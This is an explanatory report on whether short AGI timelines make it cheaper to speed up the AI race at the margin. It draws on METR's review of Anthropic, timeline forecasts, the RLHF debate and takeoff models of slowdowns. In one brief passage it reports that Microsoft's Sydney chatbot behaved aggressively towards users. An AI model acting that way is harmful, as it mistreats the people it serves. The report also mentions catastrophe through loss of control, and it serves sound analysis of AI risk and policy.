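# How short AGI timelines change the cost of marginally accelerating the AI race

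## What does it mean to accelerate the AI race at the margin, and why might timelines matter?

Marginal acceleration of the AI race is the small amount by which one company, product, hire or investment brings forward the arrival of powerful AI. Several companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable systems, and the others would continue if any one of them closed. Someone who joins or funds one of these companies therefore slightly changes both when powerful AI arrives and who is likely to build it first. If the company is more careful than its competitors, this support gives the world less time to prepare but makes it more likely that the leading developer will use its position well.

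Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faces this question most directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls its strategy a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and that its safer practices attract recruits, which pushes competitors to match them. Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but well enough, and he now wants the whole industry to adopt pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast capabilities improve.

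### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that does nearly all of it better than the best people. Timelines are forecasts of when either will arrive, and "short" timelines put the date within about three years.

A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. A lab with a six-month lead could in principle stop adding capabilities for most of that time and put its staff and computing power into safety work before a rival caught up. How much a lead matters depends on the length of takeoff, the period of fast progress between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the length of a similar gap, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of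 fields. It gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. A three-month lead is a minor advantage if takeoff lasts ten years, but it could decide who controls the most powerful systems if takeoff lasts ten months.

A careful lab is a frontier developer that takes more safety precautions than its rivals, and the counterfactual leader is the developer that would be ahead if the careful lab were slower or absent. Whether any particular company counts as careful is disputed, and Anthropic's recent record contains evidence for both sides. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company gave outside evaluators what they called "unprecedented access to internal data". The same evaluators concluded that Anthropic's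 public risk report of August 2026 understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

### How fast the race is already going

Those evaluators work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Over 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, they studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they reviewed employee surveys and data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself.

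The public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the rate had roughly doubled, though its staff would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. At twice the earlier rate, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

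The estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster and could explain the drop. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that messier work may not have sped up as much.

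METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In giving that reason, Anthropic acknowledged that competitors who learned how one lab got faster could get faster too, which is a form of marginal acceleration. In METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

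A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the study, sets out why:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Compute did not cause the speed-up, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. If the two had contributed equally to past growth, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
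2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up has to be the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

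The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, but other weights would be unlikely to change the direction of the result, which is that extra effort at one lab speeds up the frontier much less than proportionally. This holds for small changes too. On the same assumptions, a lab with 10% more research labour would improve its algorithms about 5% faster and its models only about 2.5% faster.

### How near AGI is now thought to be

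METR's report led several forecasters to move their dates earlier within days. Interpreting the new dates takes some care because people who give timelines are often predicting different events, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) forecasts superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad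 range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Other forecasters give much longer timelines. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, counts AI as AGI when it outperforms a top-10% expert on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026) reports the panel's median in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be scored. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a range of dates instead of a single one, and *Monday AI Radar 18* summarises it.

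| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median "perhaps" early 2028 |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years |
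| Ord, in *Monday AI Radar 18* | 2026 | AGI | 80% range of 3 to 100 years |
| LEAP panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050 |

Different definitions do not explain this spread. LEAP's milestone is easier to reach than TED-AI, since it requires less skill on fewer tasks and allows a high price, yet the panel's median falls more than twenty years later. The survey closed six months before METR published, which explains some of the gap. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that expert forecasters with strong records in geopolitics had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is also a reason to discount 2050, but a weaker reason to trust 2027, because 18 months of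 results are little evidence about whether the last stretch before AGI will go as smoothly.

Short forecasts have also changed a lot. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) put the median for AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he pushed it back to the end of 2029, but by November he expected superintelligence, a harder milestone, almost two years before the end of 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project both assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so their dates would change if governments or companies did.

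### Adding up the trade

Because the dates are so uncertain, it helps to ask how the tradeoff changes with the date. The accounting below is this report's own and does not come from the works it discusses. "Risk" means the probability of a catastrophe from AI, such as people losing control of it.

change in risk = m × v + r − q × g

- m is the calendar time lost, in months, because the careful lab went faster.
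- v is the risk that each lost month adds, since alignment research, security, testing and regulation have less time to get ready.
- r is the risk that rivals add by reacting, for instance by cutting tests to catch up.
- q is the rise in the chance that the careful lab is the one in front.
- g is how much riskier the world would be with the counterfactual leader in front instead.

A positive total means the extra speed made things worse. As an invented example, suppose a careful lab's extra speed shortens timelines by half a month, each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and rivals' reactions add 0.1 points. Suppose it also raises the lab's chance of leading by 2 percentage points, and the alternative leader is 10 points riskier. The speed then adds 0.1 + 0.1 points of risk and removes 2% of 10 points, or 0.2, so the effects cancel. If the alternative leader were 20 points riskier,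 the speed would cut risk by 0.2 points. If the gap stayed at 10 points but each lost month added 0.4 points, the speed would raise risk by 0.1 points.

Both r and g could be negative. If the Race to the Top works as Amodei hopes, a careful lab's success makes its rivals safer, so r is negative. The term g would be close to zero if every developer, careful or not, were about equally likely to lose control of what it built, and negative if the supposedly careful lab were riskier than its rivals.

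People who think short timelines make acceleration less harmful expect m to be small and g to be large. The same push brings AGI forward by less when less time is left. Speeding up the whole field by 1% brings AGI forward by more than a month if it was ten years away, but by less than four days if it was one year away. When AGI is close, a reckless rival also has little time to become more careful, and governments have little time to force it to, so today's differences in caution are likely to be the ones that matter.

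Their opponents answer that v and r grow. When twelve months remain, each month is a twelfth of the time left to prepare, and much of the preparation has not started. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. Rivals who believe the race is almost over may also be less willing to do safety work that would make them fall behind.

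Short timelines reduce m, the months lost to a given percentage speed-up, but can raise v, the value of each month, and the two effects can cancel exactly. If each month of preparation is worth its share of the time remaining, a 1% speed-up loses 1% of the preparation whether AGI is one year away or ten, so m × v stays the same. The loss is greater under short timelines only if the value of a month rises proportionally faster than the number of months remaining falls. That might happen if the most important work cannot begin until researchers have nearly finished systems to study.

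## How much time does one lab's extra speed take away?

The calendar time lost before AGI, m in the accounting above, is usually much smaller than the lab's head start on any one product or method. Rivals would have made many of the same advances soon afterwards, and research continues whether or not the public can use the latest model. Estimates of m range from a few days to about five months, depending on the event and on how quickly the estimators think others would have caught up.

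### How one lab speeds up the others

A lab's own research moves the date of AGI directly if the lab is ahead of everyone else. A lab that is behind can still move the date by making other developers faster.

One way a lab's progress speeds up its rivals is through its methods. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, published "scaling laws" that predict how much a language model improves with more data, more computing power and a larger network. Any company could then estimate how well a bigger model would perform before paying to train it. Leaks and departing staff also spread unpublished methods.

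Products matter because they attract money. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, but its leaders committed to building one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them.

Competition can also bring forward a rival's release date without bringing AGI forward by as much. *was releasing claude 3 net negative*, a LessWrong post about the model Anthropic released in March 2024, considers a scenario in which OpenAI responds by releasing its next model three months early. OpenAI would be unlikely to save that time by cutting training, because the new model has to be better than Claude 3. It would be more likely to cut safety testing or product development. The public would then get the model sooner, but OpenAI's researchers would be no further along.

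Hiring probably has the smallest net effect of these, at least at first. A lab that recruits a strong researcher from a competitor gains roughly what the competitor loses. A lab adds to total progress when it trains newcomers or recruits people who would otherwise have worked outside AI.

### What others would have done anyway

Suppose a lab finds a method that makes the whole field 5% faster, and someone else would have found it six months later. The field gains 5% of six months, or about nine days. After that it would have had the method anyway, so it stays nine days ahead. If the other discovery had been three years away, the gain would have been about 55 days. This discount for what others would have found anyway is called replaceability, and most disagreements about acceleration are about how large it is.

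The same reasoning roughly limits how much time a whole lab can take away. If the leading lab closed tomorrow, the second-placed lab would still reach AGI, and the delay would be about the length of the lead. A lab with a three-month lead therefore brings AGI forward by about three months at most, apart from its effects on other developers. The delay would be shorter than the lead because the closed lab's staff and computing power would go to rivals.

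Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the discount is large. He argued in 80,000 Hours' 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that little would change if safety-minded people withdrew from AI development, because many of the remaining developers either do not believe in the risks or accept them.

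### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

The most detailed public attempt to estimate how many weeks one event took off AGI timelines dates from early 2023. It concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards harder alignment techniques. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, and critics argued that his safety research had made AI far more profitable.

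In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He argued that it had mattered little to revenue so far, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but outside the top ten, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

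Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier models, and that no lab except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable at first. He said so many things influence AI investment that if each had an effect this large, together they would explain far more variation than there is.

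Habryka then showed how he had reached the figure:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 was somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion, counting what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally.
2. It could easily have been higher or lower by about 50%, depending on markets and products.
3. Products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT, as by far the biggest AI product, could plausibly account for 8–20% of the product share, which gives $10 billion.

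Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly, and under that definition he was "probably happy to agree". An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of the total. They still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result.

| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of an average dollar | 1–2 weeks for the whole rise, or under 1 week if it lasts a single year | No separate estimate |
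| Adjustment for where the money goes | None | 3–5 times more harmful than average |
| Effect of the whole release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano did not show the arithmetic behind his estimate of 1–2 weeks, but a simple model gives a similar answer. If investment doubles every year, a lasting 2% increase puts spending about 10 days ahead of where it would have been, and a 5% increase puts it about 26 days ahead. AGI also depends on ideas and skilled people, so its arrival date moves by less than spending does. If half of the gain carries through, AGI comes 5–13 days sooner. If investment grows 50% a year instead of 100%, the same increases put spending 18–44 days ahead.

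Habryka's figure is larger than Christiano's partly because he expected much of the money that followed ChatGPT to go straight into attempts to build AGI, while most AI spending goes into applications that do much less to speed up AGI. Applying his multiplier to Christiano's 1–2 weeks gives 3–10 weeks. He raised this to 8–16 weeks to allow for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and for the new money attracting more investment.

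They also disagreed about replaceability, which Christiano called "a huge correction term". He thought ChatGPT went viral because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have noticed no later than the release of GPT-4, which came less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was right, the wave of investment that followed ChatGPT would have come a few months later without it.

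In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users, which seemed to test whether a chatbot could be sold without RLHF. Habryka suspected that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that the next best method was not good enough for a commercial product. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it kept repeating itself in a way that some older models trained without RLHF did not. Both were guessing how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case settled little.

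The two estimates are closer than the argument suggests. Even Habryka's upper figure, for the product he considered the most important in the field, is under four months. Both men also thought that the number of new people and companies entering AI might matter more than the weeks lost.

### The case against "others would have done it anyway"

Weeks after Christiano's post, the AI safety company Conjecture replied with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which makes three objections to his use of replaceability.

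The first objection is that other people are slower than the argument assumes. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so obvious ideas could go unused for a long time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of enthusiasts. This objection is strong for the years before 2023 but weaker now that several companies are spending heavily to find the same improvements. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method four months later.

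Conjecture also argues that small early gains have large effects later because progress is exponential. This is only partly right. If capability doubles every six months, a one-off 5% gain creates a gap in capability that keeps growing, but it brings every later milestone forward by about 13 days, whether it comes in the first year or the ninth. An early gain brings milestones forward by more than this only if it also raises the growth rate, for example by attracting researchers or producing AI that speeds up research.

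The last objection is that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their accelerations would quickly add up. If a hundred people each brought AGI forward by three days, together they would bring it forward by ten months. But individual effects can't simply be added. A commenter on Christiano's post described two co-founders, neither of whom would have started a successful company without the other. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so adding their claims counts it twice. Adding individual effects can also give too small a total. If two labs are about to publish the same method, neither changes anything by holding back alone, but they would change a great deal by holding back together. Replaceability is therefore a reasonable guide for one lab's decision but a poor one for a norm that many labs might follow.

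If others would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's work did less harm and also brought less benefit, since the world got the safety improvements only slightly earlier. He answered that developing RLHF earlier let researchers start sooner on the next problem.

### How much Anthropic has added

In another 2023 exchange, in the comments on an essay about reducing AI risk, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by 3–5 months in about nine months, mostly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. The critic saw no other company at that level, since Google had not yet released a comparable model, and so thought OpenAI could have waited longer without Anthropic.

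The essay's author replied that an earlier product does not mean equally early advanced AI. Even if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, it would have continued its research, and the leading labs already had enough money to work at close to full speed. The reply set out two ways in which investment might respond:

- Investment might depend on how long the boom has been under way. Launching ChatGPT three months early would then start the boom three months early, and later investment would also come about three months sooner.
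- Investment might depend on how impressive the best public model is. GPT-4 would then have attracted the same money on the same date, and the timing of ChatGPT would have mattered little.

The author expected the truth to lie between the two. The critic thought 3–5 months was a minimum, because earlier investment brings more chips and more researchers. The author did not see how moving a series of steps forward by three months could move the end by more than three months. That is correct unless the early steps make the later ones faster, as the critic's view requires. The 3–5 months is best read as an upper estimate, since it assumes that a change in release dates changes the date of advanced AI by the same amount.

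The author's view had also changed with the circumstances. In mid-2022 a careful lab risked setting off an investment boom, but by 2023 ChatGPT had already set it off, so one more competitor added much less. Another LessWrong writer similarly concluded in 2025 that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened timelines significantly, while Anthropic's current work shortens them only a little. Anthropic had apparently leaked little about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek made the approach well known, and other frontier labs were already racing one another. The writer made an exception for research on automating AI research, where Anthropic's contribution would be larger if only a few companies were seriously pursuing it.

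### What short timelines change

A lasting 1% speed-up of the whole field removes about 1% of the time left, which is 36 days if AGI is ten years away but four or five days if it is 15 months away. To remove 36 days from 15 months, a lab would have to make the field almost 9% faster.

Replaceability also reduces the effect of one lab's extra speed. A lab that uses AI to do its research can rediscover a rival's method sooner, so each discovery gives the field a shorter head start. If rivals need three months instead of six to rediscover a method that makes the field 5% faster, the original discovery saves the field between four and five days instead of nine.

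The main reason to doubt that m shrinks this much is that one lab may now account for more of the progress. Suppose four equal labs learn from one another so quickly that they advance together. If one becomes 4% faster, the field becomes 1% faster, and over 15 months AGI comes four or five days sooner. If instead each lab keeps its discoveries to itself and relies on its own unreleased models, the leader alone determines when AGI arrives, and a 4% speedup at that lab removes about 18 days. That is four times as much, but still only half of what a 1% speedup of the field removes over ten years. Speeding up the lab in second place would remove nothing unless that lab overtook the leader.

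Recent evidence suggests that the leading labs are moving towards the second case. METR estimates that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and the company is keeping the details from competitors. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, had already estimated in July 2026 how much AI might be raising the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that each researcher was getting about 2.8 times as much done. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 times to allow for AI writing longer code than people do.

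The speedup for the lab as a whole is less certain, because research also depends on computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses this. It was written after Anthropic described the productivity gains from its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The table gives different estimates of how many times faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. The last two columns show what each estimate implies for a leading lab that gains 10% more research labour, assuming that progress rises as a fixed power of labour and that the lab alone determines when AGI arrives.

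| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Gain in progress from 10% more labour | Time removed over 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 5.4% | 23 days |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 4.2% | 18 days |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Redwood Research | 8 times | 3.2% | 14 days |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times | 1.8% | 8 days |

Anthropic's figure now looks too high. If it were right, METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the company's progress would mean researchers were working tens of times faster, but Anthropic's staff informally put their speedup at about 12 times. By the other three estimates, a 10% increase in labour takes away two to three weeks, and 10% is a large increase for any one hire, investment or product to cause. A researcher who joins a team of a thousand adds about 0.1%, which by the same arithmetic takes away a few hours.

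These calculations assume the speed-up stays constant until AGI arrives. But if AI does much of a lab's research, each gain might bring the next one sooner, so a small speed-up now would grow over time. Simulations of AI progress include this feedback, as well as the opposing tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

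## How do forecasting models turn a small change in speed into days or months?

Takeoff models simulate the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. They start from a lab's present computing power and research staff and project, step by step, when its AI will reach milestones. Rerunning the simulation with one input slightly changed shows how many days each milestone moves. Many published estimates of this kind come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in late 2025 and has revised several times since.

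### The loop inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows one leading lab and repeats four steps:

1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute. Software efficiency is how much ability the lab's methods produce from each unit of computing power. If it doubles, the lab can train a model that would previously have needed twice as many chips.
2. More effective compute produces a more capable AI.
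3. A more capable AI does more of the lab's research. It takes over coding first. Later it also chooses which experiments to run and draws conclusions from them, a skill the modellers call research taste.
4. The extra research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Most of this fits into two equations:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

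growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ difficulty

Research effort combines human staff, AI labour, research taste and the compute that runs experiments. Difficulty rises as software improves, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Software progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than difficulty. For example, if one doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and the stronger AI that results raises research effort by 60% while difficulty rises by 40%, the next doubling takes 6 × 1.4 ÷ 1.6 months, or about five and a quarter, and the one after that is shorter still. If effort had risen by 40% and difficulty by 60%, the next doubling would have taken almost seven months, and further progress would have depended on the lab buying more chips.

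The modellers use METR's time horizon to connect effective compute with ability. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The modellers extend this trend and guess how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a lab's whole coding staff, a milestone they call Automated Coder. The next milestones, in order, are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence, which they define as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

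Data supports only some of the model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the forecasters run the simulation many times with different values and report the median. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence in months. In others, the feedback loop stalls until the lab has more compute.

Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In response, they kept their model's settings and discarded the simulated runs that did not match METR's figure. The median date for SAR in the remaining runs was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation gave July or September.

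Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes an older model of the same loop. He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times more effective compute than 20% automation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, crossing that gap would take four years. In his simulations, AI's own contribution to research makes the crossing about 2.5 times faster.

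In Davidson's model, spending on chips and research also rises as AGI gets closer. The AI Futures Model uses a fixed projection of compute growth that does not respond to progress, and so does ronbodkin's variant of it, as he notes in *AI Takeoff* (2026). An investment boom like the one that followed ChatGPT therefore shortens timelines in the AI Futures Model only if the forecasters revise the projection by hand.

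### What the loop does to a small gain

If a lab's rate of progress depends only on how good its AI already is, a lucky discovery that puts it three days ahead brings every later milestone forward by three days, just as it would under steady exponential growth. Feedback from better AI to faster progress therefore does not by itself make a one-off gain grow when measured in days.

The simple rule for a lasting increase in speed also holds when AI does research. AI's contribution to research shortens the time to AGI, but a lab that moves 1% faster at every point still cuts the remaining time by about 1%.

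Compute weakens both effects. New chips arrive on construction schedules, so a lab that is ahead in software reaches each level of ability sooner but with slightly less hardware, and loses part of its gain.

The rule is hard to apply because the forecaster first has to estimate by what percentage a change in staff, compute or working practices alters the rate of progress. Most of the published work on that question concerns slowdowns.

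### Modelled slowdowns

Forecasters mostly publish the effects of slowdowns because companies and governments are debating which ones to adopt. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for capabilities research for a set number of days. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic has promised to try 14. A pretraining delay postpones the first large stage of training a new model while other research continues. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into capabilities research, which leaves more for customers and safety work.

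Three sets of modellers have published estimates of delays. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers the waiting periods and the pretraining delay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a cap. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model themselves and continued the forecast to superintelligence (ASI).

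| Slowdown | Modeller | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | SAR | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | SAR | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Lifland | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | "Dangerous capabilities" | 2–3 days |
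| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. The two sets of results for waiting periods agree more closely than they first appear to, because Gould and Bostock count days to a later milestone. The figures for the pretraining delay and the cap are harder to compare with the others because "dangerous capabilities" and "intelligence explosion" are less precisely defined than SAR or TED-AI.

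The waiting periods add so little delay because research continues during them. As Gould and Bostock explain, the lab keeps working with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If all research halted during every wait, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, more than twice the modelled 37 days.

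In the model, postponing a pretraining run delays progress even less, because the lab keeps improving its methods in the meantime. A run that starts six weeks late has better software. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay to progress.

Real waiting periods could have smaller effects than the simulated ones. Lifland generously assumed that the 60–90 day rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, but Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities, and only research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang writes that the effect would also depend on whether the waiting period starts with an early version of the model or the finished one, and whether the rule blocks only the model's use or also the training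 of its successor. She prefers to block only use, arguing that blocking training would let better methods accumulate for the next run and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

### Why later milestones move further

In Lifland's results, a 14-day wait delays SAR by two weeks and TED-AI by four weeks. The delay grows because the lab has slightly worse AI on every day of takeoff.

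In a simplified version of the loop, a lab's daily progress is proportional to the strength of the AI doing its research, and that strength doubles every four months. If the lab always uses a model that is two weeks old, its research AI is about 7% weaker than it could have been, so the lab progresses about 7% more slowly and takes about 8% longer to reach any given level. A milestone three months away slips by 7 days, one six months away by 14 days, and one a year away by 28 days.

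With a 60-day wait and the same doubling time, everything takes 30% longer, and a milestone a year away slips by about 110 days. This wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but the delay is only 3.9 times as long, because when progress is slower, a 60-day-old model is less far behind. Gould and Bostock's results show a similar pattern, with 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting for a 14-day wait and 2.1 for a 60-day wait.

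Real takeoff may be faster than steady doubling. If AI doubled in strength every month, a two-week-old model would be more than a quarter weaker than the newest one, and each further week of waiting would widen the gap. This is why the effect of a deployment lag builds up slowly and then becomes large, whereas a compute cap takes effect at once. Two members of the AI Futures Project, posting as elifland and romeo, would ideally combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-term one (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026).

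### Reading a slowdown in reverse

The published delays can also serve as estimates of small accelerations, since a slowdown and a speed-up move a lab in opposite directions along the same path. If a lab took one day less to test each new model and get its own researchers working with it, it would reach superintelligence two or three days earlier at Gould and Bostock's rate of 2.6 to 1.

This gain is limited because the lab has no waiting time left to cut once researchers use a new model on the day it is ready. Cutting the wait therefore could not speed the lab up by as much as a 60-day wait would slow it down.

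Larger slowdowns also mislead in another way, as the 15% cap shows. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, about 66% of compute goes to capabilities work. Capping that share at 15% would cut it by 51 percentage points and, by their estimate, delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That works out to about seven days per point, which suggests that a company could bring the intelligence explosion forward by a week by moving 1% of its compute from customers to research.

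That is too high, because speed is not proportional to compute. In simulations with a modified AI Futures Model, cutting a lab's research compute tenfold slowed progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The model's equations make speed roughly proportional to research compute raised to a power, and a sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies a power of 0.78.

- Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, which makes progress 3.2 times slower. If the intelligence explosion was six months away, it is now 19 months away. The delay of 13 months is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.
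- Going from 66% to 67% increases research compute by 1.5%, which makes progress 1.2% faster. Over six months that saves about two days.

Across the 80% range, the saving is 1.5 to 2.5 days. The large cut has a far larger effect per point because each point removed is a bigger fraction of what remains. Estimating the effect of a small push therefore requires the slope of the curve at the lab's present position, which the headline figure for a drastic policy does not provide.

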